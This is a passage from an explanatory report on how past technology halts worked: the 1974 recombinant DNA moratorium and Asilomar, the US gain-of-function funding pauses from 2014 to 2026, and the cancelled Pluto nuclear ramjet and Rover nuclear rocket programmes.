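NIH then loosened its rules as evidence accumulated. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a dangerous one. In December 1978, NIH lowered most containment levels and exempted the experiments that seemed least hazardous. It also set up a procedure for changing the rules and used it about every three months over the next few years. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and some American high schools taught them.

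### Did everyone comply?

Berg and Singer, who had both helped to organise Asilomar, wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists "universally observed" the moratorium, but did not explain how they knew. The National Library of Medicine uses the same phrase. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, more carefully claimed that there were no known violations. Violations could have gone undetected because nobody was checking for them. The Berg committee had no inspectors, and scientists did not have to register their experiments.

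Many people could have broken the moratorium. Berg said that Boyer and Cohen's method "made it possible for anybody to do anything," and the requests for plasmids show that some researchers had wanted to do the deferred experiments only months earlier. Not all of them were academics who depended on NIH. The scientists at Asilomar included five from the Soviet Union and employees of General Electric and the drug companies Merck and Searle.

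Other scientists might have discovered a breach in two ways. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the key enzyme, and Cohen had isolated the plasmid, so a newcomer might have had to ask a signatory for materials. Scientists also had to publish a discovery to get credit for it, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. But a scientist could have done the work quietly in the autumn of 1974 and published after Asilomar, and a company or military laboratory might not have wanted to publish at all.

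There is better evidence of people complying. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments of the first kind, which he was already doing, and not to begin any of the second. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an article in the history of science magazine *Distillations*, reports that Baltimore set aside work on the polio virus that would have used the new technique. Watson's impatience at Asilomar also suggests that the moratorium was a real constraint, since he would have had less reason to demand its end if people were ignoring it.

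A case under the later guidelines suggests that a breach could stay hidden for months. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at UCSF, began copying the rat gene for insulin in a new plasmid called pBR322. NIH's advisory committee had approved the plasmid, but the director had not yet certified it, as the rules required. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, did the same with the gene for rat growth hormone. Ullrich learned of the mistake at a laboratory meeting on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria until March, destroying them on the 19th. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid, and in May his superiors announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the first attempt.

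The public found out on 30 September, when a reporter for *Science* broke the story, nearly eight months after the laboratory learned of its error. That delay was longer than the whole moratorium. The researchers said they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their mistake, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977). The longer timetable did not fully emerge until a patent lawsuit in the 1990s, in which the judge cast doubt on the findings of investigators at UCSF and NIH. Although the experiment was harmless and pBR322 turned out to be safer than the plasmid that replaced it, two scientists at a leading laboratory broke the rules, and their colleagues did not make it public.

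Cook-Deegan counts one other real violation. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The violation was deliberate, and Cline also broke the rules that protect human subjects. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. A widely publicised accusation against Charles Thomas of Harvard, who said openly that the dangers were imaginary, turned out to concern only missing paperwork, but NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months during the investigation.

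Nearly all the scientists who might have done the deferred experiments likely put them off, given that so many of them discussed the work openly and no accusation from those months has surfaced in fifty years. But a few quiet breaches would probably have left no trace, so no one can know from this record that the moratorium was "universally observed."

### Why scientists went along

Many of the scientists were afraid of the experiments. Cook-Deegan lists genuine concern about the hazard as the first reason they complied, and laboratory workers would have been the first to fall ill. When Berg had his own staff tested after a 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, all of them had antibodies to SV40, which meant the virus had already entered their bodies. None became ill, but it was hard to argue afterwards that microbes stayed contained in the laboratory.

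The field was also small, and its leaders had signed the letter. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, lists the field's size among the factors that seem to have mattered. Scientists who defied the request would have had to face the signatories at conferences. Two signatories, Boyer and Cohen, were the leading users of the technique, which made it harder to dismiss the letter as an attempt by slower rivals to hold back the leaders. The Academy's endorsement also helped by making the request look less like an impulse of a few Americans.

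Dependence on NIH money explains less about the moratorium than about what followed. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support from anyone who broke its later guidelines, but no grant required compliance with the 1974 letter. Scientists, including those in some European laboratories with NIH grants, might reasonably have guessed that NIH would remember who had ignored the letter. That threat was much weaker than a written rule, and it did not apply to company laboratories.

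Fear of legislation came mostly later as well. The threat was still vague in the summer of 1974, and it became vivid only when lawyers spoke at Asilomar, with one day of the moratorium left. In 1977, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA, some with fines and licences. None had reached the floor of either chamber by the end of the year, and none became law. But while the bills were pending, scientists knew that a scandal could lead to legal controls, and companies had a reason to follow guidelines that did not bind them.

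The committee also asked for little. It named only two kinds of experiment, so a laboratory could turn to other molecular biology for a few months. Everyone had to wait, so nobody who complied expected to lose a discovery to a rival. The pause was meant to be temporary. According to Distillations, Watson had suggested the international meeting partly to limit the delay. Cook-Deegan compares the moratorium to a motor race in which drivers "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag," and doubts that they would have accepted a permanent limit on their engines.

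These explanations overlap, and no one tested them separately. But scientists were worried about the hazard and had little to lose by waiting from the first day, whereas the grant rules and the bills in Congress came after the moratorium had ended, so the first two better explain what happened in 1974. They were also the most likely to weaken over time, because each uneventful year would have made the danger look smaller and scientists would have lost more by waiting longer.

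### Regret, a narrow agenda and a patent

Watson soon called himself a "jackass" for signing the letter, and by 1977 he thought the moratorium "a silly emotional response." He has a point about the consequences. The scientists' announcement that their own experiments might be dangerous attracted politicians who knew little about the research. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, talked of Frankenstein, and in 1976 the city council called its own moratorium on the riskier work at Harvard and MIT. Even Berg told a senator in 1977 that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous."

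The technique has caused no documented harm to public health, but that does not show the moratorium was a mistake. As Grace notes, a scientist could think the danger unlikely but still worth a delay. Baltimore has said that matters would have been a lot worse without the letter, and Berg and Singer credit the scientists' openness with preventing restrictive national laws. Their claim is hard to test, because the letter also helped create the alarm that led to the bills.

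Another complaint concerns what the scientists left out. At the opening session, Baltimore ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and military uses of the technique. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and who should control the research, but did not. Science for the People, an activist group, argued in an open letter to the conference that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely by themselves, and asked them to continue the moratorium until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

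Berg and Singer replied twenty years later that the omission was deliberate, because there was too little time and the applications were too speculative to consider. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, since the participants barely managed to agree about containment. The objection remains that people outside the laboratories would share the risk and had no vote. Cambridge provided a partial test of whether their votes would have changed anything, and on safety, at least, laypeople there came to much the same answer as the scientists. The council appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. After months of testimony, the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions.

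Stanford's patent is more awkward for the moratorium's reputation. Niels Reimers, who managed the university's licensing, read about the frog gene experiment in the *New York Times* in May 1974 and saw its commercial promise. Cohen gave the university a formal description of the invention on 24 June, a month before the letter he and Boyer signed was published. Stanford filed the application in November, shortly before the legal deadline.

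Two of their co-authors, John Morrow and Robert Helling, objected and refused to sign statements that they were not inventors. Morrow asked how anyone could patent work that NIH had mainly paid for. Berg knew about the patent application before Asilomar and worried that publicity would distract from the discussion of safety. Most participants do not seem to have known about it. When Helling asked Cohen about it at the conference, Cohen refused to discuss it.

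Cohen said in his defence that the university had taken the initiative and that he would not profit personally. Reimers told NIH that Stanford would use its control of the patent to prevent misuse, and Cohen later said that companies would have to follow the NIH guidelines to get a licence. That could have given the guidelines some force over industry, which had no legal duty to follow them. Yi finds little evidence that it worked, and Reimers conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint.

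The patent filing did not breach the moratorium, because it described experiments that Cohen and Boyer had already done and the committee had not asked anyone to give up legal rights. But it did create a conflict of interest. Cohen and Boyer had asked scientists worldwide to wait while Stanford was preparing to license the technique, and the scientists who decided at Asilomar when to resume did not know this. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, fourteen months after the conference.

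### A halt that held by ending

The moratorium held because scientists lifted it when they had promised to, before the reasons for defying it had grown. Those reasons grew quickly during the race to make human insulin in bacteria. An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory in 1977 wrote that among its competitive young researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules." Other competitors found legal ways to avoid the restrictions. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's Harvard team took its insulin experiment to England, where the regulations were less strict, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978). The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the human material. Genentech won the race by building an artificial insulin gene from chemicals, which avoided the restrictions on natural human genes.

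All this happened under guidelines that allowed most of the work to go ahead. A moratorium that still banned that work in 1977 would have had to restrain equally ambitious scientists, with no grants to withhold and no promised end. Grace does not think it obvious that the scientists could have stopped the field indefinitely, even if the experiments had looked too dangerous to do at all. Many of them believed that nobody should restrain science, and they wanted to get back to their own projects. Clear evidence of danger might have persuaded them to stop anyway, but a shared feeling that the risk was moderate might not have.

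NIH's advisory committee did keep one kind of work off limits for much longer. From the mid-1980s it said it would not "at present" consider proposals to make inherited changes to human DNA. No American law backed this policy, and for about ten years it met little resistance, largely because nobody knew how to make such changes safely and doctors saw few uses for them. Then in 1995 researchers proposed a way to spare children a disease inherited through their mothers' mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry their own genes. The method moved the nucleus of one woman's egg into another's. By 1997, Cook-Deegan reported, a pregnancy using this or a similar technique was under way somewhere, without federal research money. Because the method used no recombinant DNA, the doctors did not need the committee's permission.

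## Authority over grants: the gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 to 2017

Authority over grants is a weaker form of the power that Congress used against the supersonic airliner. A funder can stop only work that it funds and that its definition covers. The work of the doctors who moved nuclei between human eggs in the 1990s met neither condition. A virologist who loses an NIH grant can look for other money or redesign the experiment to fall outside the definition.

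The funding pause of 2014 takes its name from "gain of function," a very broad term. The U.S. Government (2014) defined it as any modification that gives a biological agent a new or enhanced activity. Much of this work is fairly safe. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* describes altering viruses to yield more vaccine or to infect laboratory animals so that researchers can test drugs in them. The controversy concerned a small part of the field, in which scientists make a dangerous virus more contagious or more deadly to learn how it might evolve in nature. Supporters hope the results will help countries prepare for a pandemic, while critics fear that an escaped virus could start one.

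### From bird flu to a funding pause

The controversy began when two NIH-funded groups altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led one group, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led the other. In January 2012 an international group of researchers declared a moratorium on H5N1 work that lasted until 2013, according to The Verge Today's *White house halts research into super strains of infectious diseases* (2014). Like the biologists before Asilomar, they had only their professional standing to enforce the moratorium, which covered just one virus.

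In June 2014, as many as 75 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were exposed to anthrax, and a few weeks later Food and Drug Administration staff found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage, as Akst reported in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. These incidents made it harder to trust that even a well-equipped laboratory would contain a modified virus, although they were unrelated to the H5N1 studies.

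The White House announced the funding pause on 17 October. It covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) barred new grants for such projects and further instalments of existing grants. NIH still accepted applications for such work, and reviewers were not to mark them down for it. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

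The government halted contract research that was already under way, but only asked scientists with grants to pause theirs voluntarily. Those scientists had some reason to comply, because anyone who ignored the request would still lose the next instalment of funding. Complying was also fairly easy, since NIH staff could help a laboratory redirect its grant to experiments that the pause didn't cover.

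The pause was to end when the government adopted a policy for funding this kind of research. That condition was clearer than the one in the biologists' 1974 letter, but it left the timing to the government. Officials planned to take 12 months but took 38, which prolonged the halt. Under Kennedy's conditions for the supersonic airliner, delay had kept the work going.

### Three years of review

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee, led the review. It drew on a 1,000-page risk-benefit assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. At a January 2016 meeting, a working group reported that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried risks large enough to need more oversight (minutes in NSABB, 2016). Existing policies did not cover all of these studies.

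Experts who spoke at the meeting disagreed about the assessment itself. Tom Inglesby, who directed a centre for health security at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, thought it overstated the benefits by relying mainly on the opinions of people who favoured the research. Gryphon's staff partly confirmed this, saying that all the researchers they had interviewed did gain-of-function work as well as using alternatives, and that most of those who used only alternatives had not responded. Fouchier thought the assessment exaggerated the danger, because it left out the extra precautions that laboratories like his took and because nobody had recorded a laboratory infection with the viruses in question. Inglesby wanted better data on accidents, without which neither man could show how likely an escape was.

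The board delivered its report in May 2016 and recommended that a government department review the riskiest proposals before anyone funded them, according to Wolinetz's *Update GOF Policy Development*. That was 19 months into the pause, and the government took another 19 months to put the advice into effect. The White House issued guidance for departments in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent, published its framework on 19 December, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

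### How many projects stopped

Published counts of the affected projects differ. In November 2014 the U.S. Government said that NIH had identified 18 projects that might include experiments subject to the pause, and warned that the number could change as NIH discussed the details with the scientists. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) also gives 18 and says that seven later received exemptions. But when the pause ended, Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported 21. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, gave the *New York Times* the same total and said 10 had received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

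The figures probably differ because 18 was a provisional count from the first weeks, while Collins was looking back over the whole pause. The best estimate is therefore that the pause affected 21 projects and that NIH let 10 of them go ahead. Both pairs of figures leave 11 projects without an exemption.

The official record shows what happened to only two of the projects that stopped. *Research Reviews*, published by ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, lists all four projects reviewed under the 2017 framework. NIH had approved two of them in 2013, both on avian influenza. When the pause halted them, NIH redirected the money within each grant to other research. In 2018 it sent both projects to the new HHS review group, which approved them on condition that the scientists change them to lower the risks and increase the benefits. The money was released in 2019, more than four years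 after the pause began.

The other two proposals were referred in 2019 and 2024. According to ASPR, the review group found the parts involving enhanced pathogens unacceptable as proposed, and NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one. The Congressional Research Service had reported that the 2019 project was approved with extra safeguards and that the scientists then switched to other methods, but ASPR's account is more recent and comes from the department that ran the review.

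The fate of the other nine or so projects is less clear. When the pause ended, officials had still not decided what to do about a handful of influenza and MERS studies, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*. Discover reported that the rest would have to resubmit their proposals and that the delay had made some of the research outdated. The pause may therefore have ended some projects permanently without anyone deciding that they were too dangerous.

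### What the pause did not reach

The definition excluded much related research, including computer modelling and experiments on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus. Kawaoka told CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, for its article *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, that his laboratory had spent part of the pause studying how bird flu adapts to mammals in a system without live virus. He planned to propose the live-virus experiments once the pause ended. This complied with the pause, since the government had wanted scientists to use safer methods. But scientists could still study the questions that had caused the controversy, and the laboratory was ready to return to the riskier work.

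The best-known dispute over the definition concerns a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The pause could apply to the foreign laboratory because NIH was funding some of its work. In 2016 NIH managers referred experiments proposed under the grant to an internal committee that decided which studies counted as gain of function. The committee let them go ahead, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, which the campaign group U.S. Right to Know based on released emails. The agency that had awarded the grant therefore also decided whether the pause applied to it. Critics say that both the pause and the later framework should have covered the project, while NIH maintains that it met the criteria of neither. The dispute intensified after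 Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, and the origin of that virus is still disputed.

The pause could not stop research done without American government money. Fouchier could have carried on in the Netherlands with European funding, and an American company could have done the same work with its own money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety. The main exception is a programme that regulates who may possess certain listed agents. Privately funded scientists who don't work with those agents have generally been free to do as they like.

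### Did the pause change anything?

The pause worked roughly as its designers intended, apart from the delay. It ended when there was a policy, as they had said it would. In the meantime, NIH moved money away from the disputed experiments, and the two projects in the official record restarted only after a review and under new conditions. The framework also gave officials grounds to refuse work that NIH's scientific reviewers had already judged worthwhile, and officials used those grounds twice.

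Critics thought the government had settled for too little. Inglesby wanted to see the framework working before the pause ended, and objected that it exempted virus surveillance. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long argued for stricter controls, called the framework "a small step forward" but criticized its requirement that applicants show no safer method could answer their question equally well. He said a scientist who asked whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets would always pass, because only the dangerous experiment could answer that question. The review group later found that neither of the two avian influenza projects had a feasible, equally effective alternative. But this test was one of eight, and the next two proposals still failed.

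The framework applied to any pathogen, not just the three kinds of virus in the pause. But it covered only work likely to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, whereas the pause had covered an increase in either quality. This narrower criterion helps explain why HHS reviewed only four projects in about seven years. Some scientists may also have withdrawn or redesigned proposals to avoid review, but the Congressional Research Service found no public figures on how many. HHS also seemed to be the only department that had set up a review process.

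The pause probably had little effect on how much risky research was done worldwide. It held back at most about twenty projects, and about half of them soon got permission to continue. Its more lasting result was that a few of the most dangerous proposals had to pass review by officials outside the agency that wanted to fund them.

### A second halt, from 2025

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, covering enhanced pathogens and other research that someone could misuse to cause harm. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order replacing it.

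The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. The definition covered any infectious agent or toxin. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, gave grant holders until the end of the month to search their own projects for such work. NIH also refused to consider exceptions, although the order had allowed for them and the agency had granted 10 during the earlier pause.

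The wider definition covered very different research. By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease. An NIH official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely cause of the sudden pandemic that critics of the ferret experiments feared. The American Society for Microbiology led a written protest, objecting that the suspended research was already under close review and that stopping it would hold back treatments and diagnostic tests.

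The new policy was due within 120 days of the order but took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) includes a funding ban and sends borderline proposals to a single independent review body. The table compares it with the earlier rules.

| | 2014 pause | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any pathogen | Any biological agent or toxin |
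| Work covered | Likely to make the virus more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Likely to yield a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen | Any of seven kinds of enhancement that could seriously harm society |
| Effect | No new or continuation funding | Department reviews before funding | Funding ban; review of borderline cases |
| Work without federal money | Not covered | Not covered | Some institutions must report it |

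The policy replaces lists of pathogens with a judgement about risk, and its scope depends heavily on the phrase "significant negative societal consequences." The government's definition, an event with "a substantially negative outcome," is little more specific, though it gives examples such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Lipsitch said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, Huxiu reported. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The vague definition gives officials more reach than the 2014 wording did, but makes it harder for scientists to know in advance what they may do. Those who misjudge it and violate the policy could lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

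The government has also tried to use its grants to learn about research that it does not fund. A university that takes federal life sciences money must now report any such work that other funders support. The government strongly encourages the university to stop that work but does not require it to. Institutions that take no federal money do not have to report. The policy also bars American funding for any life sciences research in countries of concern. This removes the conditions that came with the money, so a laboratory that finds another funder can continue without them.

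NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the suspension would end once agencies had issued guidance and set up the review body, which could then review the borderline projects. The policy set deadlines of 18 October for the review body and 17 November for guidance to research institutions, although another passage gives agencies until mid-January 2027. By late November, some scientists had been waiting for well over a year. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still advised institutions to watch for guidance, and ASPR was promising details of the review body "at a later date."

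Trump's order had also called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days. That deadline passed on 1 November 2025, as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*. The 2026 policy says only that a working group will explore the options. It also says that stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation. The Heritage Foundation wants Congress to act because the next president could cancel an executive order as quickly as Trump replaced the Biden policy. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky has repeatedly introduced a bill to create an independent review agency. According to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*, that agency would review projects before they receive federal funding, so a company using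 its own money would still not need its approval.

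## Cost and the missing customer: the US nuclear ramjet and nuclear rocket

On 20 May 1964, engineers at the Nevada Test Site tested a nuclear reactor designed to power a cruise missile. They ran it at full power for nearly five minutes, and it performed much as they had predicted. Six weeks later the government cancelled the project, called Pluto. A nuclear rocket programme that tested its reactors in the same desert basin also had a good technical record when it ended in January 1973. Nobody had banned either machine. The two cases test the claim that a funder may stop a project that works if nobody needs the result enough to justify the cost of finishing it.

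### Sunk cost, remaining cost and substitutes

Only the remaining cost should count in a decision to finish a project, since the money already spent, known as sunk cost, is gone either way. A substitute makes finishing less worthwhile. Let V be the value of the finished machine to its funder, S the part of that value that a substitute already provides, and R the remaining cost. Finishing makes sense if

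V − S > R

Suppose a missile would be worth $900 million to an air force and would cost another $500 million to finish. If the air force has no substitute, it should finish the missile. If existing rockets already provide $700 million of that value, the missile adds only $200 million, and the air force should stop. The amount already spent does not affect either decision.

Pluto and the nuclear rocket both stopped when the next step was to build vehicles and fly them, which costs much more than testing an engine on the ground. The remaining cost of a project usually falls as engineers make progress, which ought to make a successful project harder to stop. But because development costs come in steps, a run of good ground tests can bring a funder to the most expensive decision of the whole project.

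### A jet engine that burned nothing

The US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran American nuclear research, assigned the Pluto reactor to the Livermore laboratory in California on 1 January 1957. According to *The Flying Crowbar* (Herken, 1990), Pentagon planners feared that the Soviet Union might learn to shoot down ballistic missiles, and wanted a missile that could fly in under Soviet defences. It was to travel close to the ground at about three times the speed of sound and drop hydrogen bombs on up to a dozen targets.

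An ordinary jet engine burns fuel to heat air, whereas Pluto's would have used a reactor. Booster rockets would first have brought the missile up to speed, because a ramjet has no compressor and cannot start from rest. The missile's motion would then have forced air into the inlet, compressing it and heating it to about 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. The air would have passed through narrow channels in the reactor, with walls at about 2,500 degrees. There it would have heated up further and expanded, leaving through a rear nozzle faster than it had come in and pushing the missile forward.

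A reactor can run for a long time on a little uranium, so the missile could have circled over the ocean for hours awaiting orders. But the reactor's heat would have weakened or melted most metals, and graphite, which the nuclear rocket used, deteriorates quickly in hot air. Livermore chose beryllium oxide, a brittle ceramic, and the Coors Porcelain Company made nearly 500,000 pencil-shaped fuel elements from it. Because the missile had no crew, it needed only a few thousand pounds of shielding, compared with more than 100,000 pounds for the nuclear-powered aircraft that the Air Force had also tried to build.

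### The Tory tests

The first of Livermore's Tory reactors to run, Tory II-A, was a scaled-down version. On 14 May 1961 it reached 50 megawatts, a third of its design power of 160 megawatts, for about a minute, according to the laboratory's *Tory II-A reactor tests. Final report*. In three later runs that year, the engineers took it close to or beyond its design power. When they dismantled the reactor, they found cracks in many fuel elements but no blocked air passages.

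Tory II-C was full-sized and light enough to fly. Engineers tested the reactor on a railway wagon and simulated the airflow of flight with compressed air. They stored 1.2 million pounds of it in 25 miles of oil-well casing, enough for a five-minute run, and heated it by blowing it over steel balls.

Barnett (1964), in *The Tory IIC Test Operations*, reported that the run on 20 May 1964 averaged 480 megawatts for about 285 seconds. Other accounts give its power as 461 or 513 megawatts, but neither figure is the average. The 461 figure comes from a table in Barnett's longer report, *Tory IIC Test Operations* (1965), which lists how long each measurement stayed above roughly 95 percent of its steady average. The 513 figure appears in Herken's article and a Nevada National Security Site fact sheet, but in neither of Barnett's reports. It may be a brief peak or a different calculation.

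Barnett found no visible change in the core after the test, and less than 0.2 percent of the radioactive fission products had escaped with the air. The test did not show that the reactor could last a whole flight, which would have taken hours, and nobody had built the missile. But when Pluto was halted, its engineers knew what to do next. The people closest to the work believed they had a practical engine, and most of the technical witnesses before Congress agreed that further ground tests would prove little more.

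### A weapon that nobody had ordered

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964) describes the dispute over the project just before its cancellation. The article plainly favours Pluto, so its account of the missing customer is more convincing. Theodore Merkle, who led the work at Livermore, said in 1958 that a nuclear ramjet was feasible: "It is just a question of do you want it or not?" By 1964 the Defense Department had still not issued a formal requirement for the missile.

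The AEC had asked for $8 million for the coming year, to finish testing Tory II-C and begin an improved reactor. In April the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members had supported Pluto for years, recommended cutting the improved reactor. To try to force the Defense Department to commit itself, it also warned that the programme should end unless the government decided within a year to test the engine in flight. In June the House Appropriations Committee left only $1 million, to mothball the project until there was "a military system and a requirement for it." It cited the successful May run as a reason to stop, since the reactor had been proved and there was no vehicle to put it in.

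Harold Brown, the Defense Department's research director, wanted to keep developing the technology on about $20 million a year. But Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had generally described improved strategic weapons as unnecessary and wasteful. The project had spent a little more than $200 million in nearly ten years, and flight tests would have cost another $200 million to $500 million. The department had given itself until 1 July to decide on the tests. On that day the AEC and the Air Force cancelled Pluto. Herken puts the project's total cost at $260 million.

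Ballistic missiles are the best-supported explanation for Pluto's cancellation. The Air Force was deploying Atlas and Titan missiles that could reach Soviet targets hours before Pluto could, and the Navy lost interest after it successfully tested the submarine-launched Polaris. McNamara's department expected these missiles to remain invulnerable for a long time. The magazine pointed out Pluto's advantages over them: it could carry more than 50,000 pounds of bombs, commanders could recall it after launch, and a defence against ballistic missiles would not stop it. A funder who thinks the existing weapons are good enough won't pay much for such advantages, but one with less confidence in them might. Russia has since developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which Scientific American compared with Pluto.

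The price of each missile is harder to assess, because the magazine guessed $5 million or less and Herken gives $50 million. Even if the magazine was right, the low price did not attract a buyer. The cost of the next stage mattered more, because successful flight tests would have made it awkward for the department to refuse a full weapon programme, which it said it did not want.

Chapman University's *The End* adds that American officials thought the missile too provocative and feared that the Soviet Union would copy it, leaving the United States to face a weapon it could not stop. That fear would have been sensible, but it is the weakest of the proposed reasons because Chapman's account names no official who held it, and neither Herken nor the 1964 article mentions it.

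### Why a nuclear rocket is efficient

Project Rover, the nuclear rocket programme, began in November 1955. The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico designed the basic reactors, and Aerojet-General and Westinghouse later turned them into an engine called NERVA (Nuclear Engine for Rocket Vehicle Application).

Unlike a jet, which takes in air, a rocket has to carry everything it throws out. In NERVA, a pump drew liquid hydrogen from a tank and sent it around the nozzle and the outside of the reactor to cool them. The hydrogen then flowed through channels in the graphite core, which heated it without burning it to 2,400 to 2,700 kelvin (about 2,100 to 2,400 degrees Celsius), and expanded out of the nozzle. Operators controlled the power by rotating drums placed around the core to move a neutron-absorbing material towards the fuel or away from it.

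Engineers measure a rocket's efficiency as specific impulse, the number of seconds for which a pound of propellant can supply a pound of thrust. It is proportional to the speed of the exhaust, which depends mainly on the temperature of the gas, T, and the mass of its molecules, M:

exhaust speed ∝ √(T/M)

A nuclear rocket's exhaust is hydrogen, which has the lightest molecules of any gas, with a mass of 2. A good chemical rocket burns hydrogen with oxygen, and its exhaust is mostly water vapour, with a mass of 18. At the same temperature, the nuclear exhaust would be three times as fast, the square root of the ratio of the masses, and an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory puts the advantage at nearly triple. But burning gas can be hotter than a solid reactor core can safely get, so the actual advantage is about double.

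Doubling the exhaust speed saves more than half the propellant. A rocket's mass ratio is its mass at take-off divided by its mass at the end of the burn. This ratio grows exponentially with the speed the rocket has to reach divided by its exhaust speed. If the exhaust is twice as fast, the mass ratio falls to its square root, for example from 25 to 5. Koenig (1986), in *Experience Gained from the Space Nuclear Rocket Program (Rover)*, gives the same fivefold reduction for a rocket leaving the Earth's gravity.

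### Thirteen years of tests

The early reactors broke because hydrogen rushing through the core made it vibrate, and pieces of fuel flew out of the nozzle. Los Alamos found the cause by pumping gas through reactors that contained no uranium, and then redesigned the core. The table lists the main tests in Koenig's history.

| Reactor | Date | Power (megawatts) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi-A | 1959 | 70 | Ran for 5 minutes; core damaged |
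| Kiwi-B4A | November 1962 | About half of 1,100 | Stopped when the core began to break up |
| Kiwi-B4E | August 1964 | 940 | 8 minutes near full power; restarted 13 days later |
| NRX-A6 | December 1967 | 1,100 | Ran for about an hour, the design goal |
| Phoebus-2A | June 1968 | 4,080 at peak | More than 12 minutes above 4,000 |
| Pewee | December 1968 | 503 | 40 minutes; specific impulse of 845 seconds |
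| XE′ | March 1969 | 1,100 | Prototype engine; about 28 starts |

By the end, the rocket programme's goals had risen to ten hours of operation and up to 60 starts with 99.5 percent reliability, which no test had demonstrated. The government had cancelled a planned flight test in December 1963 and kept the work on the ground. Koenig saw no technical barrier to a working flight engine. The programme cost about $1.5 billion, nearly six times as much as Pluto.

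### A succession of missions

Rover lost its first customer, the Air Force, to chemical missiles years before Pluto lost its customer the same way. The Air Force had wanted a nuclear engine as a possible back-up for its intercontinental missiles. By March 1957 chemical missiles were arriving sooner than expected, and the AEC cut the project back to Los Alamos alone. Bomb designers were also making warheads lighter, so nobody needed such a powerful rocket to carry them, according to Dewar (1994) in *Atomic energy*.

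Unlike Pluto, Rover had other possible uses. President Kennedy gave it money and a direction in the 1961 speech that proposed landing on the Moon. Its supporters suggested using it as an upper stage for lunar flights, and then for sending people to Mars. But Dewar notes that the programme never had an assigned mission and three presidents reconsidered its future every year.

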